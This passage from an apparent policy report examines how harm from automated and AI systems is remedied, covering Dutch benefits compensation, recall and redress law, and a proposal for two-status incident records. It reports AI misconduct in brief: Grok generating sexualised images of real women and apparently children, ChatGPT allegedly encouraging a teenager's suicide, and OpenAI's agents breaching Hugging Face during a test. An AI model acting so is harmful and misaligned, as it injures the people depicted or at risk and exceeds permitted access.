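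A flat minimum is a sensible way to pay tens of thousands of people without disputing each person's losses. It can't cover the losses of someone who lost a business or had to sell a house, so parents can also claim for further losses, but the handling of these claims has stalled. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July, reports more than 20,000 such claims, with about 26,000 expected. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, wrote that the original route, a committee on actual losses, would have needed at least another 10 to 20 years.

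The government has therefore moved most parents to two faster routes. SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, runs one, and the government runs the other, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"). Both use the same framework of fixed amounts and aim for a settlement with the parent. Parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but must show that the scandal plausibly caused each loss and how much it cost them. The new routes started slowly. After six months, MijnHerstel had about 2,300 registered parents and about 75 signed settlements.

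The government aims to offer every parent entitled to further compensation a final proposal by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes around 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 to keep that target within reach. Over the 15 months from October 2026, SGH would complete about 4,500 claims at its current rate and about 10,000 at the required one. According to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen told parliament in October that the target was under pressure, partly because objections to the first-stage decisions were taking so long.

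On 2 December 2026 the highest Dutch administrative court largely gave up on enforcing the deadline for deciding parents' claims for their actual losses. Parents have a legal right to a timely decision, but for now nobody can make the benefits agency honour it. *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026) reports that about 16,000 parents were still waiting. The agency had only 2,770 of their claims in hand in mid-August, and it could not tell the court how long a claim usually takes. The court kept the statutory deadline of two weeks for overdue decisions, while acknowledging that this was unrealistic. It also kept the penalty for missing the deadline at zero until June 2027, because a penalty would not speed up an agency that lacked the capacity to decide and might slow it down.

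The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers to parliament reproduced on berthub.eu, so a lack of spending does not explain these problems. The first-stage awards account for roughly a quarter of that total. Much of the rest also helps families, through debt relief, municipal support and payments to children, so it is not all overhead.

Some families also lost their children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 children have gone into care by court order since 2005 after wrongful fraud accusations and repayment demands pushed their parents into financial trouble. An estimated 5% have returned. The programme interviewed a couple whose two daughters went to a foster family when they were very young. One came home in 2025, after 10 years and nine months, and the other in 2026, after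 11 years and nine months. The parents had regained legal custody earlier, but the girls didn't come home immediately because they had built a life with their foster family.

It is unclear how many of these placements the scandal caused. A family in debt may have had other problems, and a court had to approve each removal. Parents and children wanted a state commission to reopen the individual files for this reason, but for now the commission will give only a general judgement. The junior justice minister said in September 2026 that there was no final decision. Without a review, the younger daughter can't get official recognition that the scandal caused her removal. Her father said that many affected children blame themselves.

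Children of victims may also have their own claims. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother. The tax administration had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the state had argued that its payment scheme for children was enough, but the judges found that it should have foreseen the family's distress and taken the children's interests into account. The court has yet to decide what the children lost. It stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every affected child.

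### Harm that continues after the fix: the Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot owned by the same company, to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

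On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but did little to help the women in them. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new limits still obtained sexualised images of people, even though they had told it that those people did not consent.

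Even a perfect block would have stopped only new requests. Other users could already have saved an image, posted it elsewhere or sent it to the victim's classmates. X said it removed illegal material, but the two January announcements included no search for the people depicted and no offer to compensate them. A woman who didn't use X might learn of her picture only from an acquaintance, and would then have to look for the copies herself. Switching off Robodebt at least stopped new debts, and the old ones were recorded in a government ledger, whereas there is no such record of the copies of a picture.

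The main American takedown law, the Take It Down Act, was signed in May 2025 but gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, too late to help victims in the first weeks. Platforms must now take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. But the Act covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. Victims must also find the first copy on each platform themselves. StopNCII, a free British service, helps a little with this by creating a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's own device. Participating platforms can use the fingerprint to detect copies.

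Regulators moved faster than the takedown law. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Both regulators can force a platform to change and impose large fines, which should protect other people later. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images also does more to prevent new images than to remove existing ones.

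For the person depicted, restoration would mean that nobody could find the image any more, which no operator can promise. An operator can delete the copies it controls, notify the people it can identify, and keep looking for reposts, though that search has no natural end date.

### Harm that can't be undone: deaths after chatbot use

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, as had families with similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

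Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On his phone, his parents found long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and had discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. The case had not reached a verdict by early 2026.

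Both families asked for damages and for non-monetary remedies. Garcia wanted to prevent the same thing happening to another child and to stop the company using her son's data to train its product. The Raines asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Much of this is what the UN calls a guarantee of non-repetition, which is a form of reparation. Fixing the system can be part of the remedy in cases like these because the bereaved have asked for it.

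The families got some of the changes they sought. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 21 months after Sewell's death. The companies made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them, whereas a court order with an independent monitor would be binding. Introducing safeguards also doesn't show how well they work. A teenager can lie about their age or open an account their parents don't know about.

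A confidential settlement can give a family money and spare them a trial, which may well be what they want by then. But no jury decides whether the chatbot contributed to the death, and documents that might have shown whether it did can stay private. Robodebt's victims got a much better second settlement because a public inquiry had disclosed the files.

Justice Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebt debts, and the 2026 settlement added a category for bereaved people who had a close personal relationship with the deceased. They can claim only if the debt materially contributed to the death and they have developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. They can't choose the fixed payment, so the people with the most painful claims also have to provide the most evidence and will wait the longest. Checking who was close to the deceased and what contributed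 to the death is probably unavoidable before paying compensation, but a small initial payment might have made the wait easier.

### The steps of restoration

Across these cases, restoring people involves finding them, telling them what happened, correcting the decision or record, repaying what was taken, covering further losses and letting them contest the result.

Finding people was easiest in Australia, because the government had a record of everyone it had billed. In November 2025 it sent notices of the new settlement by post, email, text message or its online portal. People still had to register by March 2026, or by mid-May if they were late. About 125,000 registered, according to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is at most 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of the rest may have had no further losses, and others may have ignored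 another letter from the benefits office. People who had money taken for an averaged debt need no evidence to receive the A$1,750, so the government could arguably have paid them without waiting for them to register. Any money left at the end of the scheme goes back to the government.

Dutch parents had to come forward themselves, mostly by the end of 2023, and someone then had to decide which applicants were victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, which would be nearly half of those recognised. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete because it relied on postal records, which show that the tax administration sent a standard letter but not how the parent responded. She refused to repeat the assessments because that would delay the operation and worry parents who had been promised certainty. Her position is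 understandable, but the number of mistaken payments will probably remain unknown. A stricter test would have prevented some of them, but it would also have turned away victims who had lost their papers years ago.

The Dutch did better at telling people what had happened. Each parent in the full assessment gets a personal case handler, who writes down the parent's own account, explains the errors year by year and apologises on the government's behalf if the parent is a victim. Parents rate this contact well in satisfaction surveys. The assessments took enormous effort, and about 360 parents had still not completed theirs at the end of 2025, some because staff couldn't reach them. The Dutch failed with the children in care, whose questions a general report can't answer.

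Correction was fairly complete for Robodebt, since Services Australia says the debts were refunded or reduced to zero. But deleting a debt from a database is one of the simplest corrections. With a care order or a circulating image, other people have already acted on the error, and correcting the original record doesn't require them to undo what they did.

A lump sum can raise a person's tax bill or reduce their benefits, so the government takes back part of the remedy. Australia's Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the new payments will not count as income for people on benefits, although the law exempting them from income tax was still only a proposal. Services Australia also asks recipients to report changes in their savings, which can separately affect their benefits. The Dutch government disregards compensation when it taxes wealth,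 but about 1,700 of the parents it supports live abroad and could lose benefits there because of their compensation. Palmen considers it unrealistic to agree on similar exemptions with those countries.

Both schemes are slowest at compensating further losses. Assessing these individually means working out what someone's life would have been like without the debt, often a decade later and with the relevant papers gone. Fixed amounts avoid most of this work but overpay some people and underpay others. Offering both, as the two countries now do, seems the best compromise, provided that the quick payment doesn't require people to give up the larger claim before they understand what it might be worth. Dutch parents can still choose an individual calculation after going through one of the flat-rate routes, whereas people in Australia have to choose one or the other.

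The Dutch figures also give strong reason to let people contest the result. Of the 43,753 recognised victims, about 14,740 failed the quick first check and were recognised only at the full assessment, when staff had more information and listened to the parent's account. If the first check had been final, about a third of the victims would have been left out. Objections to later decisions often succeed too. Of the objections it ruled on, the ministry upheld 21% in full and 16% in part. It closed nearly half of all completed objections without a ruling, often through a settlement.

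But a right to object adds to the queue. The ministry had received 19,903 objections by the end of 2025 and completed 11,200, which left about 8,700 open. A parent can wait months for a ruling on whether they are a victim before their claim for further losses can be settled. Australia's scheme first checks that assessors have treated similar claims alike, then gives people 60 days to seek a reassessment of their individual award. It won't be clear whether that works better until the first assessments go out.

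## Which legal regimes tie closing a case to a remedy?

Some legal regimes close a case only after the company has repaired its product and also reached the product's owners or paid the customers who lost money. British financial redress schemes are the most demanding of those considered here, because each firm must trace its customers, work out what it owes them and pay. American recall rules focus on removing or repairing dangerous products. European data protection law requires companies to tell people about a serious breach but leaves compensation to a separate claim.

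### Food, drugs and medical devices

Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a legal information site, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ends a recall when it determines that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. It must also be reasonable to assume that the product already on the market has been removed, corrected or disposed of, with a higher standard for greater hazards. A company therefore can't end a recall just by correcting its production line.

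According to the copy of the rules published by Lexaris, each recall has a strategy that sets how far along the supply chain the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning and how many effectiveness checks to make. In an effectiveness check, someone contacts a business that received the product to confirm that it got the recall notice and acted on it. The FDA has five levels of checks. Level A covers every business, level B between 10% and 100% of them, level C 10%, level D 2% and level E none. If a company supplied 500 hospitals and five ignored the notice, a random level C check of 50 hospitals would miss all five about 59% of the time.

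During a recall, companies generally send the FDA a progress report every two to four weeks, according to RAPS's *Section I*, a professional guide to North American rules. A company that thinks its recall has worked can ask in writing to end it. The FDA also runs its own audits, and the recall ends only when the FDA gives written notice. For infant formula, the FDA may refuse to end a recall because it was ineffective if distributors have failed to retrieve the formula, or if stocks remain in places the company doesn't directly control, according to FindLaw's *Termination of an infant formula recall*.

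The FDA also regulates software that works as a medical device. Suppose a program that reads scans has been missing some tumours. Its maker could release a patch, confirm that every hospital had installed it and probably get the recall terminated. That would protect future patients, but those whose scans the program had already misread would still need a doctor to look at those scans again. The maker can ask hospitals to do this in the recall notice, but the two conditions for ending the recall don't mention it or compensation.

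### Free repairs for recalled vehicles

American law requires the manufacturer of a vehicle with a safety defect to notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding its price less depreciation. The right to a free remedy generally doesn't apply to vehicles first sold more than 15 years before the notice. The remedy also doesn't cover any crash the defect has already caused, so an injured driver has to claim separately.

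Manufacturers must report each quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. According to NHTSA, they also report how many needed no repair after inspection and how many they couldn't reach because the vehicle had been exported, stolen or scrapped, or because mail to the owner was returned. The agency publishes a yearly list of completion rates as of the eighth quarterly report. The reports stop after a set period even if many vehicles remain unrepaired, but their owners can still ask for the repair.

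Many recalled vehicles remain unrepaired. NHTSA told Congress that 60% of the vehicles recalled by major makers of cars and light trucks between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter. Recall Masters, which sells recall services to dealers, found that 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 had been repaired by February 2026, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025's recalled vehicles, report finds*. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) reports from the same research that completion stalls between 75% and 87% over the longer term.

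The 50.3% figure includes recalls that were only a few weeks old, so it is less discouraging than it looks. Recall Masters also found that many of the 2025 campaigns had passed 90%. Both figures can be right if the largest campaigns were slow. One manufacturer accounted for almost half the vehicles, so its progress largely determines the average.

Recall completion rates stay below 100% mainly because the owner has to receive the letter, understand it, book an appointment and give up the car for a day to fix a fault they may never have noticed. Letters to the first owner don't help someone who bought the car second-hand, and dealers can run out of parts. Congress had NHTSA study two of these barriers, manufacturers' outreach and how well owners understand recall notices. A campaign also can't reach 100% if its total includes cars that have been scrapped or exported.

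A recall can reach nearly every vehicle when the manufacturer can install a software repair remotely. Tesla's Autopilot remedy reached 98.8% of vehicles, though NHTSA still doubted that it worked. In 2025, software defects led to 119 recalls covering 8.19 million vehicles, more than a quarter of the year's total. Not all of those vehicles can take updates over the air, but as more vehicles can, regulators will learn less from the completion rate about whether drivers are safe.

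### Repaying customers: UK motor finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, can set up a redress scheme for a whole industry when many firms appear to have broken the rules and their customers may have lost money. Each firm must determine whether it broke the rules, whether that caused a loss and how much it owes, and then pay. It must do so even if the customer's time limit for suing runs out after the FCA makes the scheme's rules.

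The FCA's largest current compensation scheme concerns car loans. Dealers who arranged the loans received commission from lenders, often without telling customers the details, and some could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. The FCA banned that kind of commission in January 2021, which roughly fixed the mechanism but did nothing for people who had already overpaid. The scheme followed on 30 March 2026 and covers loans taken out between April 2007 and November 2024.

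The FCA (2026) estimates that 12.1 million agreements are eligible, for an average of £829 each. It expects 75% of eligible customers to take part, so lenders would pay about £7.5 billion of a possible £10 billion. Running the scheme would cost them another £1.6 billion. The FCA thinks that handling complaints without a scheme would cost over £6 billion more.

The detailed rules, in the FCA's *CONRED 5.2 Consumer redress scheme* (2026), take each lender through its old loans:

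1. It identifies the customers who have complained and then looks for affected agreements among those who haven't.
2. It checks for an undisclosed arrangement of three kinds: commission that the dealer could increase by raising the interest rate, very high commission, or a tie that gave the lender first claim on the dealer's business.
3. It invites affected customers who haven't complained to join the scheme. They have six months to reply.
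4. It decides whether the arrangement was unfair and caused a loss.
5. It calculates the compensation and sends a decision, which the customer can dispute.

If the customer accepts, the lender has a month to pay.

Finding people is hard when a loan may be 19 years old. *Mind the (data) gap*, from the lenders' trade association CCTA, reports that the credit reference agency Equifax found up to 47% of people who took out car finance in 2007 had since moved. Under the FCA's *CONRED 5.7 Provisions relating to communications with consumers* (2026), a lender that learns its contact details are out of date must take all reasonable steps to find new ones, such as checking the electoral roll, telephoning, emailing and asking a credit reference agency. If a customer who has never complained ignores the first message, the lender must try another channel. If the customer has died, it must try to reach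 the estate. The lender also must not steer customers' answers for its own benefit.

A lender that has done all this without success may stop looking. If it later comes across a current address, it must resume, and its deadlines move back accordingly. This rule reopens an individual customer's case, much as a technical case is reopened when a fault returns. Staff don't have to continue a search that is unlikely to succeed, and the customer can still rejoin the scheme within its time limits.

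The FCA's *CONRED 5.9 Consumer redress scheme* (2026) requires lenders to report to the FCA every month until they have completed the scheme's steps for every case. A case can end without payment if the customer never replied, the lender couldn't find them or the loan turned out to be fair. Unlike a single "resolved" date, the monthly figures would show how many cases ended in each way.

The FCA also accepts some imprecision in return for speed. Most customers would receive the average of the commission and an estimate of their loss, plus interest. For loans since April 2014, the FCA estimates the loss by assuming that a fair annual rate would have been 17% lower, for example 8.3% instead of 10%. For older loans it chose 21%, partly because collecting better data would have delayed payment. A cap applies in about one in three cases, so that nobody ends up better off than if the lender had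 treated them fairly.

Almost none of this has produced payments yet. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, challenged the scheme in court, and on 2 July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it. Lenders don't have to calculate or pay compensation while the case continues, but they must still tell most complainants who won't receive anything that they won't, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*.

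The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the scheme survives and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027, about six years after the ban on the worst commissions. Revising the scheme could delay payments until 2028 or later. The FCA might instead drop the scheme and have lenders answer each complaint individually within eight weeks.

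On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17%. Wraight (2026), in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, reports that the average effect is under £10 per agreement. Barclays had been offering customers full and final settlements, and the FCA asked it to pause. The request seems sensible even for £10, because a customer who has accepted a final settlement can't easily claim the difference later.

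### Data breaches: telling people and paying them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with notice and compensation in two unconnected articles. Article 34 applies when a breach of security exposes, alters or destroys personal data and is likely to put people at high risk. A chatbot could cause such a breach by showing one patient's medical history to another. The company responsible must tell the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language, what happened, what the likely consequences are, what it is doing about them and whom to contact with questions.

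The company needn't contact people if encryption or something similar made the data unreadable, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. Fast containment can therefore remove the duty to tell the people affected, which is reasonable if the danger has gone. The company first decides for itself whether it has, but the data protection authority can overrule it and order it to tell people. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead.

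Article 34 doesn't require the company to pay anything, but Article 82 lets anyone who has suffered damage because of an infringement of the GDPR claim compensation, including for distress. A breach is not automatically an infringement, since a company with appropriate security can still be hacked. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that the claimant must also show actual damage, though it needn't be serious. Later that year, in a case about the theft of data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

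The notice often makes the claim possible, because most people can't otherwise know that someone has taken their data. But the company fulfils Article 34 by sending it. Whether people later receive money depends on whether they sue or complain, and the authority can close its file on the breach without waiting for the outcome.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable safeguards, and that the system had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters. In one incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. It had stopped using the system in 2020,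 so the incident was contained more than three years before the settlement.

The order required much more than switching the system off:

- Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.
- It had to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms or other products built from them.
- Within 60 days it had to identify the third parties that had received the images and tell them to delete their copies too, as HIPAA Journal, a publication on health privacy, reports.
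- If it ran another biometric system, it had to notify people when it added them to the database or took action against them because of a match.
- It had to submit to independent assessments, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

The announced terms include no payment to the shoppers. The duty to notify people would protect anyone a future system flagged, but it wouldn't help the girl or anyone else staff had already accused. Deleting the images stops further misuse, but it may destroy the best evidence of whom the system misidentified.

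The FTC may have had little chance of winning compensation. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use its usual route to federal court to recover money for consumers, which left it with slower and narrower routes. Rite Aid had also filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement. It closed its last stores in October 2025, when the ban had three years left.

### The EU's new liability rules

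The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give some people harmed by AI a stronger claim to compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

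An outsider could find it very hard to prove a defect in an AI model, so the directive gives claimants some help. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

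A court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but a later update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This limit helps safety, because companies would have a reason to delay repairs if they expected every patch to lose them a lawsuit.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It leaves out purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy, unless they lead to one of the listed kinds of damage. The parents of a teenager who died after using a chatbot might have a claim under the directive, but a passenger who overpaid for a flight on a chatbot's advice or a borrower rejected by a biased system would have to rely on other laws.

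The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped the borrower. For claims based on fault, it would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a company's fault to what its AI system did. National law would still have decided which losses counted, so they could have included discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

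The breaches by AI agents in 2026 have revived the argument. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that members of the European Parliament from several parties had pointed to gaps in the law. They worry that people and European businesses are not fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

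The critics have the better argument about compensation. A European company in the position of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents breached during a test, could not claim under the new directive, because only individuals can. An individual harmed by the same test might also fail, because a developer can escape liability by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. The AI Act wouldn't fill either gap, because its corrective action concerns the system.

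### Why lawsuits run separately from incident files

In some of these regimes the company or a regulator has to act first, and in others nothing happens until the person harmed makes a claim.

| Regime | Whom the company must find | Whom it must tell | Whom it must pay | What ends the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA recall | Businesses that received the product, and sometimes consumers | The same, plus the public if the hazard warrants it | Nobody | Written notice from the FDA |
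| US vehicle recall | Owners | Owners | Usually nobody; owners get a free repair, replacement or refund | Reports stop after a set period, but owners can still seek repairs |
| FCA motor finance scheme | Customers with affected loans | Complainants, and others who may be due money | Customers who lost money through unfair treatment and accept the offer | The lender has completed the steps for every case |
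| GDPR Article 34 | People at high risk from the breach | The same, or the public if individual notice is disproportionate | Nobody | The notice, unless an exception applies |
| GDPR Article 82 | Nobody | Nobody | Claimants who prove an infringement and resulting damage | Judgment or settlement |
| Rite Aid order | Third parties that received images | Those third parties, and people in any future database | Nobody, on the announced terms | The ban expires after five years |
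| Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nobody | Claimants who prove damage from a defect | Judgment or settlement |

A court hearing an ordinary claim decides what the defendant owes the claimant. It doesn't normally look for other people with the same loss or check that engineers have fixed the system. The tribunal in the Air Canada case, for example, ordered only a payment. Many claims also settle privately, so the regulator may never learn that anyone was paid.

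The timetables also differ, because an engineer can close a technical case in a week, but the first claim may arrive a month or a decade later. Under the Product Liability Directive, people have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Companies can generally be sued for 10 years after a product goes on sale, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

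The FCA's scheme shows that a regulator can tie closing a case to a remedy. If a customer is already suing over the same loan, the lender may pause the scheme case after giving at least 14 days' notice. The lender must resume the case if the customer withdraws the lawsuit or the court puts the lawsuit on hold. If the court gives judgment, the loan leaves the scheme and the lender has no further duties under it.

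## Should an incident stay open until the people harmed are restored?

An AI incident record probably works best with two statuses, one for the system and one for the people it harmed. With a single status, an incident that closes when engineers fix the system can look finished while people's losses are still growing. But if it can't close until everyone harmed has a remedy, some incidents will never close, and companies will have a strong reason not to declare them.

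### Three rules for closing

A fix-only rule closes the incident when the system works properly again. People who want a remedy can go to court, so the company that would have to pay doesn't judge its own case. Like reporting laws, the rule leaves the valuing of losses to courts, which are better placed to do it, and others can learn from the repair before the last claim is settled.

Closing an incident once the system is fixed is more often a convention than a position people argue for. Software operations teams generally do it, and Sidhu and colleagues follow the same rule in their report template, but they don't argue that victims should go without help.

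Under a restoration rule, an incident closes only when the people harmed have been restored as far as possible. The moral argument for this rule is that whoever caused the harm has a duty to repair it. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), which applies theories of reparation to the making of AI datasets, quotes the view that wrongdoers must affirm "the attempt at repair as an obligation of justice". The practical argument is that an open file gives managers a reason to keep staff and money on the search for victims. Xiao and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that changing a system can't replace direct redress, though they don't propose a rule for closing incidents.

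A two-status record tracks the fix and the remedy separately. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives this approach some support by distinguishing four responses to AI harm. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. The paper doesn't discuss incident records, but a single "closed" label could mean that any of the four was complete.

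Some organisations compensate people before they fix the system, and others change the system first. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. In Arkansas, an algorithm substantially cut the home care of nearly half the people it assessed under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state granted back payments but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm, and abandoned it only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Character.AI, by contrast, restricted teenagers' access to its chatbots before any family's lawsuit had ended.

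Read literally, the restoration rule would have let Arkansas close the incident once it had paid everyone, even if the algorithm was still running. The rule should therefore also require the state to fix the system.

### A hypothetical case: 4,000 stopped payments

Imagine a government office that uses an AI model to find benefit claims to stop. One morning a faulty update makes the model stop payments to 4,000 people who are each entitled to £100 a week. Engineers correct the model on day 9, and it makes no more wrong decisions. But the repair doesn't restart the payments. To restart them, staff have to identify each person from the model's logs, reach them and confirm their details.

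By day 90 the office has identified 3,600 people (90%), contacted 3,100 (77.5%) and repaid 2,700 (67.5%), whose payments have also restarted. It can't identify the other 400 because it had already deleted the part of the log that linked those decisions to names. Many of the 400 may have phoned to complain, but staff can't easily tell a wrongly stopped claim from a rightly stopped one without the log.

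Further searching finds nobody new, so the totals are the same on day 365. By then, 150 of the 2,700 have shown that they lost more than the missing payments. Some lost their homes when they couldn't pay the rent. None of the 150 has received anything for these further losses.

| Record | Day 9 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix-only rule | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Restoration rule | Open; nobody repaid | Open; 2,700 of 4,000 repaid | Open; 2,550 of 4,000 with no known loss outstanding |
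| Two statuses: system | Fixed, under observation | Fixed | Fixed |
| Two statuses: people | Open; 4,000 affected, nobody identified | Open; 3,600 identified, 3,100 contacted, 2,700 repaid | Open; same totals, plus 150 claims for further losses |

The fix-only record would be the same whether the office had repaid everyone by day 90 or repaid nobody. When the incident closed on day 9, the 4,000 people were missing a total of about £514,000 (4,000 × £100 × 9/7). If the 1,300 who were never repaid remained entitled all year, they alone were missing about £6.8 million by day 365 (1,300 × £100 × 365/7), 13 times the total on day 9.

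If an incident stays open until the people harmed are restored, its "open" status correctly shows that people are still waiting, but it doesn't show whether the model is still stopping payments. A regulator with 200 open incidents would want to know which ones were still dangerous.

The number of people restored also fell between day 90 and day 365, from 2,700 (67.5%) to 2,550 (about 64%). This could have happened without anyone's position getting worse, since some of the evictions may have taken place months earlier. If the office had repaid all 4,000 people by day 90, it could have closed the incident under the restoration rule before it knew about any evictions.

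A two-status record avoids these problems, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is paid. Pi and colleagues describe a case in Idaho, where people challenged the formula that set their Medicaid budgets. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula, and in 2026 the state had still not finished. An incident can stay open just as long if leaving it open has no consequences. The operator should at least have to publish its figures at regular intervals and set aside the money it still owes.

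### Can the courts deal with the rest?

Supporters of the fix-only rule can reply that people can still sue after the technical file is closed. Suing helps people who know about the error, can prove it and have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile. Of the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues analysed, affected users began legal action in 84 and affected non-users in 27. In the benefits case, someone whose payment restarted on day 9 would be owed £129, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for that. Courts are better suited to the 150 people with further losses, whose claims are larger and differ from one another.

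Closing an incident may also make victims harder to find, because staff move to other work and logs expire. If the office had stopped looking on day 9, it might have lost the names of far more than 400 people.

Announcing too early that the harm is over can have a similar effect. In the case of the fake nude images at a New Jersey high school, officials suggested that the images had been deleted and were no longer circulating. Pi and colleagues point out that the harm to the girls' reputations and feelings continued. Richards and colleagues report that the police had not recovered any of the images, so the officials could hardly have known that every copy was gone.

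The fix-only rule also produces statistics that hide whether people were restored. Suppose a second office has the same fault, fixes it on the same day and repays nobody. Both offices would report an incident resolved in nine days. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar problem with raw incident counts, which can rise because AI systems have become more harmful or because more people are using them. It proposes estimating exposure and harm separately to tell these apart. Resolution figures similarly need to separate operators that restored people from those that only stopped the fault.

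The best way to defend the fix-only figure is to rename it. "Time to fix: nine days" would be accurate for both offices and useful to engineers. The office would then need a separate figure for restoring the people harmed, which amounts to keeping two statuses.

### When the harm is permanent

If restoration had to be complete, an incident that caused a death could never close. People usually reply that the rule requires only what is possible, such as an apology or compensation. In that case, the record should list the remedy as complete and the harm as permanent, because "restored" would be false.

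Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, assess whether an incident is irreversible at four levels: whether anyone can contain it, regain control of the system, restore the technical state, and restore the state of society. An incident can be reversible at one level and permanent at another. They designed the levels for deciding which incidents need an international response, so none of them concerns an individual victim, and a restoration rule would need to add a level that does.

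Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and cite psychological harm from talking to chatbots as an example. They point to OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A company couldn't sensibly open one incident for all of them and wait for everyone to recover. Closing the incident once the system is fixed would work no better, since there may be no single fault to fix.

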